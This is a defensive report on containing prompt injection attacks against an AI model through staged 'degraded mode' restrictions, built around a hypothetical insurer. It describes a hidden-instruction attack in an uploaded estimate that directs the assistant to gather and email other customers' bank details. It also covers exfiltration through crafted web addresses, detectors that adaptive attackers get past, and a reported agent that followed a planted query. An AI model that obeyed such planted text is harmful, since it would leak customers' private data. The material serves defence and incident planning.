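# Running a language model assistant in degraded mode during a prompt injection attack

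## What a degraded mode is and how it interrupts an injection attack

A degraded mode, also known as safe-response mode, is a reversible state, planned in advance, in which an organisation keeps some functions of its AI assistant running and switches others off. Operators need one when an attacker is manipulating the assistant through the text it reads (prompt injection) and the organisation cannot easily do without the assistant in the meantime. A claims desk or a help line, for example, may depend on it all day. A degraded mode gives the operator an option between normal operation and a full shutdown.

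### The parts of an assistant

An assistant is more than its language model. In a survey of the field, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, list the parts that most such systems share, from the module that takes in observations to the interface that delivers results. For somebody who has to restrict an assistant in a hurry, the useful division is this:

- The **model** takes in text and produces text. On its own it can do nothing else.
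- The **instructions** are the standing text in which the operator sets out the model's job and its limits.
- **Tools** are other software that the model can ask to do something, such as look up a policy or send an email. Each request is a tool call. A tool call that changes something outside the conversation (a payment, a record, a message) is a write action.
- **Retrieval connectors** fetch content from a mailbox, a document store or the web.
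- **Memory** holds what the assistant keeps from one conversation to the next.
- The **output** is whatever reaches the user's screen or the next system along.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the instructions, the user's question, the fetched documents and the tool results as one run of text. An operator can do little about the model during an attack, but most of the assistant's other parts are ordinary software that the operator can switch off.

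### One attack in four steps

A hypothetical insurer has a customer assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about claims, reads documents that claimants upload, looks up customer records, updates claim files and sends email. A claimant uploads a garage's repair estimate. The second page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to collect other customers' names and bank details and email them to an outside address.

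This is indirect prompt injection: the attacker types nothing to the assistant and instead plants instructions in material that it will read. The claimant may be quite innocent, if the attacker got at the garage's computer. The attack runs like this:

1. **Hostile text enters.** The document connector fetches the estimate and passes its text to the model, hidden lines included.
2. **The model follows it.** It treats the planted lines as part of its job.
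3. **The assistant reads private data.** It calls the lookup tool for customers who have nothing to do with the claim.
4. **Data leaves, or a record changes.** The email tool sends off the list. In a variant, the planted lines ask for new bank details on a claim file, and then no data has to leave at all.

The theft needs all four steps, so the operator only has to block one. Switching off the document connector, or limiting it to copies that a person has checked, blocks step one. Restricting the lookup tool to the signed-in customer's record blocks step three. Removing the email and record-update tools blocks step four. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it cannot send email. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a similar analysis of an email assistant that reads a spam message containing malicious instructions. The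 attack needs untrusted input, private data and a way to act or communicate, and it fails if any of these is missing.

Step four has more exits than the email tool, though. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the organisation's control. A plain web request is one, because the model can write a customer's details into the address it asks for. An image that the user's browser loads from an outside server works the same way, with no tool call at all. (Hence a restriction that Meta suggests for a travel assistant, which may not visit addresses that it has put together itself.)

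A customer-facing assistant can also leak data through its own replies. If the claimant is the attacker, the insurer cannot block that route and still offer a service, so it also has to break step three by restricting what the assistant can look up. Its network monitoring would not detect the leak. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot giving one user's data to another looks, on the network, like any other successful request.

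### Why the model's refusal is not enough

Even without a switch to degraded mode, a well-trained model may ignore the planted lines at step two, and current models usually do. Syed and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attackers succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July 2026, attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the newest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as the company's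 most robust yet on an external benchmark of the same kind.

These are large gains, and an operator should take them into account, but some risk remains. Suppose each batch of 15 attempts has an independent 2% chance of success. Then about 35 batches, or 525 attempts, give an attacker even odds of at least one success. An insurer that accepts uploads from the public cannot rule out that somebody will try that often. Independence is a rough assumption, since an attacker who submits near-copies would do worse and one who learns from failures would do better.

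The second problem with relying on such averages is probably the bigger one for a degraded mode. The rates describe how a model does against a whole collection of test attacks. An operator considering restrictions often has evidence that a particular text has already got past the particular model in use, and the average is then the wrong number to use.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Training can make it favour the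 operator's instructions but can't guarantee that it always will. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to rely more on safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do.

A test by the security company Reco comes close to the insurer's case. Its researchers planted a fake internal routing note in a sales record, which an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform then read. The agent's instructions told it to treat the contents of records as data and never to obey them. It ran the planted query anyway and looked up another company's deals, which is step three of the path. One success gives no rate, but it does show how little a written instruction guarantees. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on longer office tasks, includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. (Both companies sell protection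 against such attacks.)

The results for Opus 5 are similar. In browser tests, the attack success rate was 3.7% for the model without added safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with them. According to The Decoder, the safeguards were a scanner for incoming text and a separate check that blocks dangerous actions before they run, so the drop from 3.7% to zero came from software around the model. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

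### Five levels of restriction

The scale below describes how far an operator has gone. It is specific to this report and is not an industry standard.

| Level | What the operator changes | What the insurer's assistant still does | Where the attack breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: normal operation | Everything | Only at the standing safeguards |
| 1 | Switches off the affected tool or source | Everything that does not need it; for instance, all but reading uploads | Step 1 for a source, step 3 or 4 for a tool |
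| 2 | Makes the assistant read-only: no write actions, no outbound channels, retrieval only from a reviewed copy | Looks up and explains the signed-in customer's claim, while staff make any changes | Steps 1 and 4 |
| 3 | Allows fixed, approved content only, with no tools | Shows standard answers, such as how to file a claim | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Switches the assistant off | Nothing | Every step |

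Levels 1 to 3 make up the degraded mode. At level 2, the reply to the customer is the only way left for data to get out, and it can't be removed, so the table assumes a lookup tool that opens only the signed-in customer's record. At level 3, a hijacked model could at worst show the wrong approved passage.

Each level generally requires the operator to know less about the attack than the one before. Level 1 takes away little of the assistant's usefulness, but it works only if the diagnosis is right. If the same hidden lines also came in by email, or are already in the assistant's memory, switching off uploads won't stop them. Level 2 also closes the exits, so it can work even if the operator hasn't found every copy of the hostile text. However, it requires a complete list of exits, which is harder to draw up than it sounds. Level 3 requires almost no knowledge of the attack, but the insurer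 loses most of the assistant's usefulness.

In *SafeHarness*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a comparable ladder as part of a set of defences built into the software that runs an agent. They built these defences partly because they thought existing ones could only allow or block an action, not fall back by stages. Their software sorts tools by risk and withdraws them one class at a time: destructive tools at level 1, network tools at level 2, code execution at level 3, and everything except reading at level 4. It steps down automatically when it detects an attack and steps back up after a run of safe actions (five, for example).

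The evaluation covered 200 tasks under five kinds of attack. For a single agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-thinking mode, attack success fell from 49.2% to 26.4%, while task completion fell only slightly, from 95.3% to 94.3%. The share of attacked tasks that the agent finished safely rose from 45.6% to 67.5%. In a version where a second agent criticised the first, completion dropped more, from 86.5% to 77.9%. These figures cover all the defences together, including filters and checks, so they do not show how much the ladder contributed.

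They show that staged restriction can be built into a working agent without badly impairing it. But about a quarter of the attacks on the single agent still succeeded, and the order of the restrictions would suit the insurer poorly. Ordinary write tools stay available until the last stage, so a planted request to change bank details could go through at level 3. None of the restrictions stops the agent from reading untrusted content, either. Lin and colleagues rank tools by how much damage they can do in general, whereas the five levels in the table follow the path of one kind of attack.

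### What a degraded mode is not

A permanent security setting, such as Meta's Rule of Two, is on all the time. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of the three dangerous properties within a session. If an agent needs all three, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, also belongs in this category.

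If the insurer can run at level 2 permanently, it probably should, because a permanent limit works before anyone has noticed an attack, while a degraded mode works only afterwards. Meghnagi and colleagues open with a team that discovers an injection attack three weeks after it began to succeed, and a degraded mode would have done nothing in those three weeks. The case for a temporary mode depends on functions that the organisation needs on ordinary days, such as updating a claim file, but can give up or hand to staff for a while. Having a degraded mode does not justify a careless level 0. David C goes further and suggests that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

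An ordinary outage fallback looks similar to users, with fewer functions and an apology on the screen, but it has the opposite aim. When a component breaks, the fallback tries to restore the function by another route, which during an attack may be the route the attacker needs. If the insurer switches off its document connector and the software uses web search instead, step one is possible again. An attacker, unlike a broken server, may also adapt to the response.

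Complete shutdown is the simplest alternative and sometimes the right one. Meghnagi and colleagues, who work at Deloitte in Italy, grant that it may be the safest choice for a customer-facing assistant, but a costly one. They recommend containment in stages. Containment means stopping further harm before anyone fully knows the cause. To do this in stages, an organisation must be able to cut an agent's access to one connector within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. An insurer that can't do so has only levels 0 and 4, whatever its written plan contains. Meghnagi and colleagues base their argument on professional judgement and provide no measurements.

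### The six-agency guidance of May 2026

Official advice supports the general idea. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends fail-safe defaults, under which an agent stops and refers uncertain situations to a human reviewer, and graceful degradation, under which an agent keeps working in part when some functions fail. It also recommends rolling back to a version known to behave well and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. Until standards and testing methods mature, it advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

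Two of these recommendations conflict during an attack. "Stop and escalate" leads towards level 4, while "maintain partial functionality" leads towards levels 1 to 3, and the agencies do not say which should take priority or when. Their wording on degradation is also more about functions that *fail*, as in an outage, than functions that an operator deliberately withdraws. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so an assistant that can open bank details already goes beyond their advice.

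The agencies tell organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent and recovering from the compromise, but they supply no such procedure. Their guidance does not include an order for switching things off or a measure of how much service must keep running.

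## Preparing: which workflows are essential and what each one needs

An operator who restricts an assistant during an attack needs to know what work will stop as a result. Nobody can find that out in the middle of an incident, so the organisation has to prepare beforehand, in six steps:

1. List the workflows that use the assistant.
2. Set each one's minimum service level and the longest interruption it can tolerate.
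3. Record the tools, sources and permissions that each one needs.
4. Mark the levels of restriction that each one survives.
5. Name who may order each level.
6. Build the switches and time them.

The first four steps are mostly ordinary business continuity planning, with some changes for language models. The case for all six steps is based on regulation, professional guidance and arithmetic rather than experiments.

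### Finding the essential workflows

Business impact analysis is the standard method for the early steps. For each workflow, the analyst asks what harm follows if it stops, how quickly the harm grows, and what the workflow needs to run. The first two answers give a time limit for an interruption, and the third lists what to protect or replace. A workflow is essential if an interruption longer than its limit would cause unacceptable harm.

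The analyst should list the assistant's jobs rather than the insurer's AI systems, because the insurer has only one assistant and some of its jobs are much more urgent than others. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a complete inventory of the models in production, with the owner, data, risks and criticality of each. That is a good place to start, but *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* is more useful here. It comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and it tells firms to assess each distinct service separately.

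The same chapter's factors for deciding which services matter most include how vulnerable the customers are, how quickly they need the service, whether they could get it elsewhere, and how many of them there are. For the insurer, the number of customers is a misleading guide, because most people who contact it have general questions. Far fewer have an urgent claim, such as a driver stranded at night or a family whose ceiling is coming down, but they can't wait, and no other insurer will handle the claim for them.

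An attack changes the usual analysis in two ways. First, a hijacked assistant keeps answering, perhaps wrongly, whereas continuity planners mostly ask what happens if a tool is unavailable. The FCA's list of scenarios to test, however, includes manipulated data as well as lost technology. Second, a tool is normally either up or down, but a degraded mode has several levels, so the planner needs to work out what happens at each one.

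### The insurer's peak hour

The hypothetical insurer from the previous section counted its contacts in a peak hour, because a plan that works on a quiet day may fail after a storm. The FCA also advises firms to consider peak demand when they set their limits. All the figures are invented.

| Workflow | Contacts | Assistant resolves, normally | People take, normally | Assistant resolves, level 2 | People take, level 2 |
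|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 360 | 270 | 90 | 220 | 140 |
| Claim-status lookups | 180 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Urgent claims | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **600** | **420** | **180** | **340** | **260** |

At level 2, the read-only level, the assistant answers fewer general questions because the reviewed copy of the company's documents doesn't cover everything. Status lookups work as before because they only read the signed-in customer's record. The assistant can't resolve any urgent claims, because that requires opening a claim file and sending a request to a repair or recovery firm, and level 2 removes every write action.

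The total is misleading here. The assistant still resolves 340 contacts out of its usual 420, or 81%, and a manager watching that one number might conclude that the service was holding up well. For the essential workflow it resolves nothing. The insurer therefore needs a minimum service level for each workflow, and for urgent claims it sets one in three parts:

- **Volume:** 60 claims an hour.
- **Speed:** an answer within 10 minutes.
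- **Accuracy:** the right customer's file, and a request that reaches a firm able to help.

The insurer also needs a limit on how long service can stay below the minimum. One caller waiting 12 minutes is a lapse, but an afternoon of such waits could leave people in danger. The insurer might set the limit at half an hour.

The next table records what the assistant needs for each workflow and where its part of the work survives.

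| Workflow | What the assistant needs | Where its part survives |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | Help articles; no customer data | Level 2, and level 3 for questions that a standard answer covers |
| Claim-status lookups | Lookup tool; read access to the signed-in customer's record | Level 2 |
| Urgent claims | Lookup tool; uploaded photographs; permission to write to claim files; email to outside firms | Level 1 at most, and only if the operator has withdrawn none of these |

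Urgent claims can continue without the assistant's part in them, at level 2 or even during a complete shutdown, if staff can take all 60 an hour instead of the usual 30. The calculation of whether the insurer has enough staff belongs in the plans for moving work off the assistant. According to the table, staff would have to handle 260 contacts an hour instead of 180, an increase of 44%.

### A dependency that the table hides

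The row for urgent claims depends on knowing which 60 contacts are urgent. On a normal day, the assistant identifies them by reading each opening message and adding a priority tag to the ones that sound serious. The telephone and chat software then puts those contacts at the front of the queue. Nobody listed this tagging as a workflow because no customer asks for it.

Tagging is a write action, so contacts arrive untagged at level 2. Staff then receive 260 contacts in order of arrival, with the 60 urgent ones mixed in. To keep the ten-minute promise, they have to answer all 260 within ten minutes, because any of them might be from the stranded driver. This makes the essential workload more than four times its original size. At level 4 it would be ten times the original, since all 600 contacts would arrive unsorted.

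The insurer could allow tagging as an exception at level 2, but that would leave a possibly hijacked model in charge of the queue. Hostile text could then move an urgent claim to the back without stealing anything or changing any record that an investigator would think to check. A safer replacement is a website button and a phone menu option, both working without a model, for anyone who is hurt or stranded, or whose home is still taking damage. Some customers will use them to jump the queue. If a tenth of the 540 non-urgent callers did so, the urgent queue would grow from 60 to 114 an hour, which is still less than half of 260.

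Sorting is probably not the only such dependency. Staff may rely on a summary that the assistant writes when it hands over a conversation, or their own search screen may use the connector that the operator is about to switch off. The operator can look for these dependencies by following one urgent claim from the first message to the arrival of the tow truck and noting which person or program did the work at each step. The operator then adds these to the list of needs, alongside the assistant's own tools.

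### What financial regulators require

The law requires many financial firms to do much of this analysis. The UK rules and the main EU provision both apply to services that depend on a language model, though neither mentions language models.

**The UK's binding rules**, as distinct from its guidance, require a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which FCA (2021) defines as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service". The firm measures the tolerance in time and in any other unit that matters. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) places the tolerance at the first point where the harm becomes intolerable, so for the insurer it is the half hour below standard, not the ten-minute answer.

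The firm must also be able to stay within its tolerance during a "severe but plausible" disruption. It has to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service, which should reveal the priority tags. It must repeat the exercise at least once a year and after any material change to its business, and its governing body must approve the written record. The FCA expects the firm to report it if it exceeds a tolerance.

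The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2024) applies these duties to banks, building societies, larger insurers (those under the Solvency II regime), payment and e-money institutions and some investment firms, among others. Firms with a registered office outside the UK are exempt. A hospital or a retailer has no duty under this chapter, but either could use the method.

Under the FCA's guidance, a firm should generally not keep within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to its clients. It may resume a degraded service, but usually only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of staying unavailable until everything is fixed. This passage is about resuming service after a disruption, but the same test seems to fit an operator entering a degraded mode. The insurer, for example, could not defend leaving a hijacked assistant in charge of bank details on the ground that urgent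 claims had to be answered in ten minutes. The May 2026 guidance from the six cyber agencies left open whether safety or continuity comes first, and the FCA partly settles that question for the firms it regulates.

**The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* lists the firms DORA binds, including banks, investment firms, insurers, reinsurers and insurance intermediaries. The smallest firms have lighter duties.

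Article 11, which the law firm Hannes Snellman publishes in full, explicitly requires a business impact analysis. The analysis must cover business functions, supporting processes, outside suppliers and information, and how they depend on one another. The article also requires plans that enable containment "suited to each type of ICT-related incident". A firm that would respond to an injection attack only with its server failure plan would have trouble showing that it meets this requirement. Firms must test their plans at least yearly, and all but the smallest must include cyberattacks in the tests.

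A supplementary regulation fills in details that matter for a degraded mode. Under Springlex's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024), the plans must state the conditions for activating and deactivating them. Springlex's *Article 24 Components of the ICT business continuity policy* adds roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures. On the conflict between safety and continuity, a recital to DORA takes much the same line as the FCA: firms should give priority to resuming work, but never in a way that endangers the security of their systems or data. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties of their own.)

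The UK's FCA rules cover services to clients but not internal processes such as payroll, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA issues final set of rules to improve operational resilience*. The EU's DORA refers to "functions", which can include support functions that keep the core business going, according to the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA. Once somebody notices that urgent claims depend on the sorting of contacts, the insurer can account for it under either set of rules. Under DORA, it could designate sorting as a critical function in its own right. In the UK, it would record sorting as one of the resources behind urgent claims.

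### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI, and at present it adds the least. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers only high-risk systems, and it permits a degraded mode without requiring one. These systems "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* explains a fail-safe plan as a mechanism for safely interrupting a system when something abnormal happens, which sounds closer to level 4 than to level 2.

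The same article's paragraph on cybersecurity is firmer. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs, and to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injections are plausibly such inputs, so a provider could present a degraded mode as its measure for responding to them.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*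 (2026) gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses. An assistant that answers questions and updates claim files is probably not on the list. If the insurer sells in the EU, DORA should shape its plan now, rather than the AI Act.

### Who may order each level

CoSAI advises organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to disable or roll back an AI system. In its example, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, and an AI engineer carries it out. Legal and compliance staff advise, and the communications team is kept informed. The example assigns these roles once for the whole model, so an organisation with a degraded mode has to assign them for each level of degradation.

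The insurer lets the security analyst on shift order levels 1 and 2 without consulting anyone first, as long as the analyst tells the claims manager immediately. Moving to level 2 by mistake at the peak hour sends 80 extra contacts to staff, but the analyst can reverse it. Moving too late may leak bank details, which cannot be undone, so it makes little sense to require a meeting first. The insurer tells its lawyers about these two levels afterwards, whereas CoSAI's example would consult them beforehand.

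Levels 3 and 4 also remove status lookups, so the incident commander decides whether to use them after speaking to the claims manager. Either person may be unreachable at night, so the insurer lets the analyst order any level after five minutes without an answer. Some managers will dislike giving a junior employee the power to shut off customers' main point of contact, but without this rule an attack could continue until someone senior wakes up.

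This authority is separate from responsibility for the damage afterwards, so an analyst who knows who is responsible may still not know whether to press the button. Responsibility is also unclear in many organisations. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 28% of respondents said the board or executives would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and 20% did not know who would be.

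### Building and timing the switches

Each switch that puts a level into effect must both restrict the assistant and send the affected work somewhere else. If the insurer moves to level 2 but opens the staff queue for urgent claims 15 minutes later, about 15 claims will be waiting by then, and the oldest will already have missed the ten-minute limit. The two changes should happen together. If they can't, the queue should open first.

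The switch must also be outside the model, because the model may not follow a written instruction. If a supplier runs the assistant, the insurer must find out whether it can operate the switch itself or has to call a support line. The FCA expects firms to understand the people and technology behind a supplier's service, and DORA requires them to test continuity plans for outsourced functions in particular.

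The time to withdraw a tool runs from the authorised person's order until a trial request to that tool fails in both existing and new conversations. Existing conversations need testing because they may keep the tools they started with, even after the control panel shows the tool as off. The insurer should measure this time more than once, including during a night shift, and record the slowest result.

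Many organisations apparently don't have such a number. ISACA asked more than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, security and related fields how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

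These figures are easy to overinterpret. ISACA's releases give no sampling method for 2026. Its 2024 poll ran online, and ISACA's *The AI Reality* quotes a margin of error of 2 percentage points for its 3,270 responses. The standard formula gives roughly that margin for a random sample of that size, but it accounts only for random sampling error, not for who chose to answer. People who open a survey about AI governance may be more worried about it than their colleagues, or better prepared.

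The poll's wording also limits what it shows. An auditor may answer "I don't know" even if an engineer in the same organization knows the halting time. The 32% reported what they believed rather than what they had measured. The question was about a complete halt, so the answers don't cover withdrawing a single tool. The poll is decent evidence that the kind of people who would help to run an incident commonly don't know how long halting takes, but weak evidence of how long it does take.

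Even the confident answer would be bad news for the insurer, because a halt that took the full 60 minutes in a peak hour could let another 600 contacts pass through the compromised assistant.

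## Deciding when to restrict the assistant and how far

The insurer's security analyst can order level 1 (one tool or source off) or level 2 (read-only) without approval, but will often have to decide before anyone knows whether an attack is under way. The analyst therefore needs rough estimates of how likely an attack is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### What each signal proves

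| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flags a text | The text looks like an injection | Whether it is one, and whether the model followed it |
| The assistant makes an unusual tool call, such as looking up a customer unconnected with the claim | The assistant has gone wrong | Whether an attacker caused it, and through which text |
| Data goes to a new destination | Data may have left the company | Whether the destination is hostile (a newly hired repair firm is also new) |
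| A customer or employee reports a strange answer | The output was odd | Whether an attacker or an ordinary model error produced it |

An alert about a text and a record of misbehaviour are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. If the analyst finds a hidden line asking for other customers' bank details, and finds that the assistant looked up those customers one minute later, there is little doubt that the assistant followed the injected instruction.

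In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced a playbook for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the assistant, when, and through which service, then look at what it accessed, and finally use this context to judge the alerts. According to TechInformed, the playbook treats a positive flag for a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules) in the logs as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is likewise only an outlier worth checking, because heavy users and automated jobs can produce it too.

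Severity labels don't supply the missing probability. Microsoft rates its credential theft alert only medium severity, although TechInformed explains that the alert covers credentials that have already appeared in a model's response. Under the playbook, investigators check whether anyone listed access keys within an hour of such an alert, which would suggest that somebody is using the leaked credentials.

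The insurer's analyst will start from the alert but can spend a few minutes finding out which conversation, source and tools it involves. The logs may not be enough for this. Microsoft's audit logs record who did what and which files the assistant accessed, but they omit the full text of prompts and answers, which investigators must get with another tool. The insurer should give the analyst access to that tool in advance.

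A lack of alerts is weak evidence that no attack is under way. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario from March in which a finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article, and an instruction hidden at the end of the web address makes the summary more negative. The tool changes no records and sends nothing out, so the only trace is the slanted summary. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a hijacked purchasing agent leaves normal-looking logs because it acts under its own trusted identity.

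Experimental evidence also supports this. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a web-browsing agent protected by a detector. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or other stored data, the agent also finished the job the user had asked for. The user's satisfaction is therefore no evidence against a successful attack.

### Why most alerts are false

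Suppose the insurer's assistant reads 10,000 items a day, counting uploads, emails and documents, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. The share of alerts that are real is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

About 11 of every 12 of the detector's alerts are false, because harmless items far outnumber hostile ones. If 100 of the 10,000 items were hostile, 48% of the same detector's alerts would be real. An alert therefore deserves more weight when the insurer already has reason to expect an attack, such as when another insurer has just reported one.

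Field data give a similar figure. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million web pages that a browser agent had read in real use and that either a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had flagged. A panel of three models judged that 5.3% of these pages contained a real injection. This figure only approximates the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, because the phrase matches were a sample and models did the judging, but it suggests that 8% is realistic.

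### What current detectors achieve

Chen and colleagues gave 16 models a standard detection prompt and 18,350 web pages, half of which contained an injection. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set each of three released detectors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested them on instructions hidden in emails and tables. *PromptSleuth* (2025) compared eight defences on a new set of attacks.

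The last column below applies each pair of error rates to the insurer's 10,000 items. The miss rates for the three detectors from Chen and colleagues were calculated from their published scores.

| Detector | Harmless items flagged | Attacks missed | Alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, web pages (Chen and colleagues) | 1.4% | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, web pages (Chen and colleagues) | 4.0% | about 20% | 2% |
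| GPT-6 Astra, web pages (Chen and colleagues) | 14.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Best compromise among eight defences (*PromptSleuth*) | 12% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version, hidden instructions (Biswas) | 14.5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version, hidden instructions (Biswas) | 2.7% | 97% | 0.1% |
| ProtectAI-v2, hidden instructions (Biswas) | 39.7% | 69% | 0.08% |

The tests differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking, and BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as its test pages. Its results also depend on the format of the pages. When it received them as Markdown, a plain-text format, it flagged 7.4% of the harmless ones, which would cut the share of alerts that are real to about 1%. Operators should therefore measure false alarms on their own documents, in the format the detector reads.

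In the last row, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 31% of the hijacked ones, so an alert from it was weak evidence against an attack. Biswas traced this to the detectors responding mainly to harmful wording, which an instruction to change a model's behaviour may not contain. The surrounding text also affects the score. ProtectAI-v2 gave the same instruction an average attack score of 0.600 in meaningless filler and 0.007 in a coherent document of the same length. A repair estimate with a planted line is that kind of coherent document. All three detectors also flagged harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, at rates between 13% and 46%.

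These rates come from fixed attacks, but real attackers can revise theirs. When Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.5% of the original hostile pages. They then let an automated attacker revise its injections, with up to 64 attempts per injection. The attacker succeeded on 84.2% of 1,024 tasks, compared with 93.6% when the agent had no detector, and nearly all the successful pages (848 of 862) got past the detector. In a much smaller test, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted and none of the 20 afterwards.

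Alerts are more likely to come from a clumsy attacker, or from a skilled attacker's early attempts, than from the attempt that works. Several nearly identical inputs flagged from the same source may be an attacker practicing, so an analyst should treat them as much stronger evidence of an attack than the same number of unrelated alerts.

Monitoring for unusual tool calls presents a similar difficulty. *OTora* (2026), which studies attacks that make agents waste effort, notes that strict limits on repeated calls cause false alarms, while loose limits let slow attacks continue.

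### A rule for choosing a level

Restriction is worthwhile when:

probability of a real attack × loss that the restriction prevents > cost of the restriction

Suppose a working attack costs the insurer $100,000 an hour. Level 2 costs $2,000 an hour, or $25 for each of the 80 extra contacts that go to staff in a peak hour. Level 4, a complete shutdown, costs $20,000 an hour. If there is an 8% chance that an attack is working, a level that stopped the whole loss would save $8,000 an hour on average. That justifies level 2 but not level 4. Level 2 breaks even at a probability of 2%, and level 4 at 20%.

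This simple version can mislead in a serious attack. At a probability of 50%, both levels would pass its test, but the choice between them should depend on how much *extra* loss a shutdown would prevent. The next table adds invented estimates of the share of the loss that each level stops.

| Level | Cost per hour | Share of loss prevented | Net gain per hour at 8% | Net gain per hour at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
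| 1: one tool or source off | $500 | 50% | $3,500 | $49,500 |
| 2: read-only | $2,000 | 90% | $5,200 | $88,000 |
| 3: approved answers only | $8,000 | 98% | −$160 | $90,000 |
| 4: off | $20,000 | 100% | −$12,000 | $80,000 |

Level 2 is the best choice when the probability of an attack is 8%. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs another $6,000 an hour and prevents another 8% of the loss, so it makes sense only if the analyst is more than 75% sure that an attack is under way. With these numbers, level 4 is never the best choice, even if an attack is certain. It would be the best choice if level 2 or 3 prevented much less of the loss than assumed, or if the possible loss were several times larger.

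### Where the rule needs correcting

**A single alert about a text doesn't justify level 2.** The 8% is the probability that a flagged text is hostile, but the loss of $100,000 an hour occurs only if the model follows it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, unrevised injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. Even at 4%, the probability of a working attack is about 0.3%, so level 2 saves only about $300 an hour, for a cost of $2,000.

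The result changes if the attacker keeps revising the attack. After repeated revision, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant of seven models and 95% against the least resistant. At the 31% rate, the probability of a working attack is about 2.5%, just above the 2.2% at which level 2 breaks even in the table. When the evidence is an unusual tool call, the probability of an attack doesn't need to be reduced to account for failed attempts, because the assistant has already done something wrong.

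Because nobody knows how large the loss from an attack would be, the analyst can instead calculate how large it would have to be to justify restricting the assistant. If a working attack seems about as likely as not, level 2 is worth its cost once the loss exceeds about $4,400 an hour. Judging whether stolen bank details would cost more than that is much easier than estimating the loss itself.

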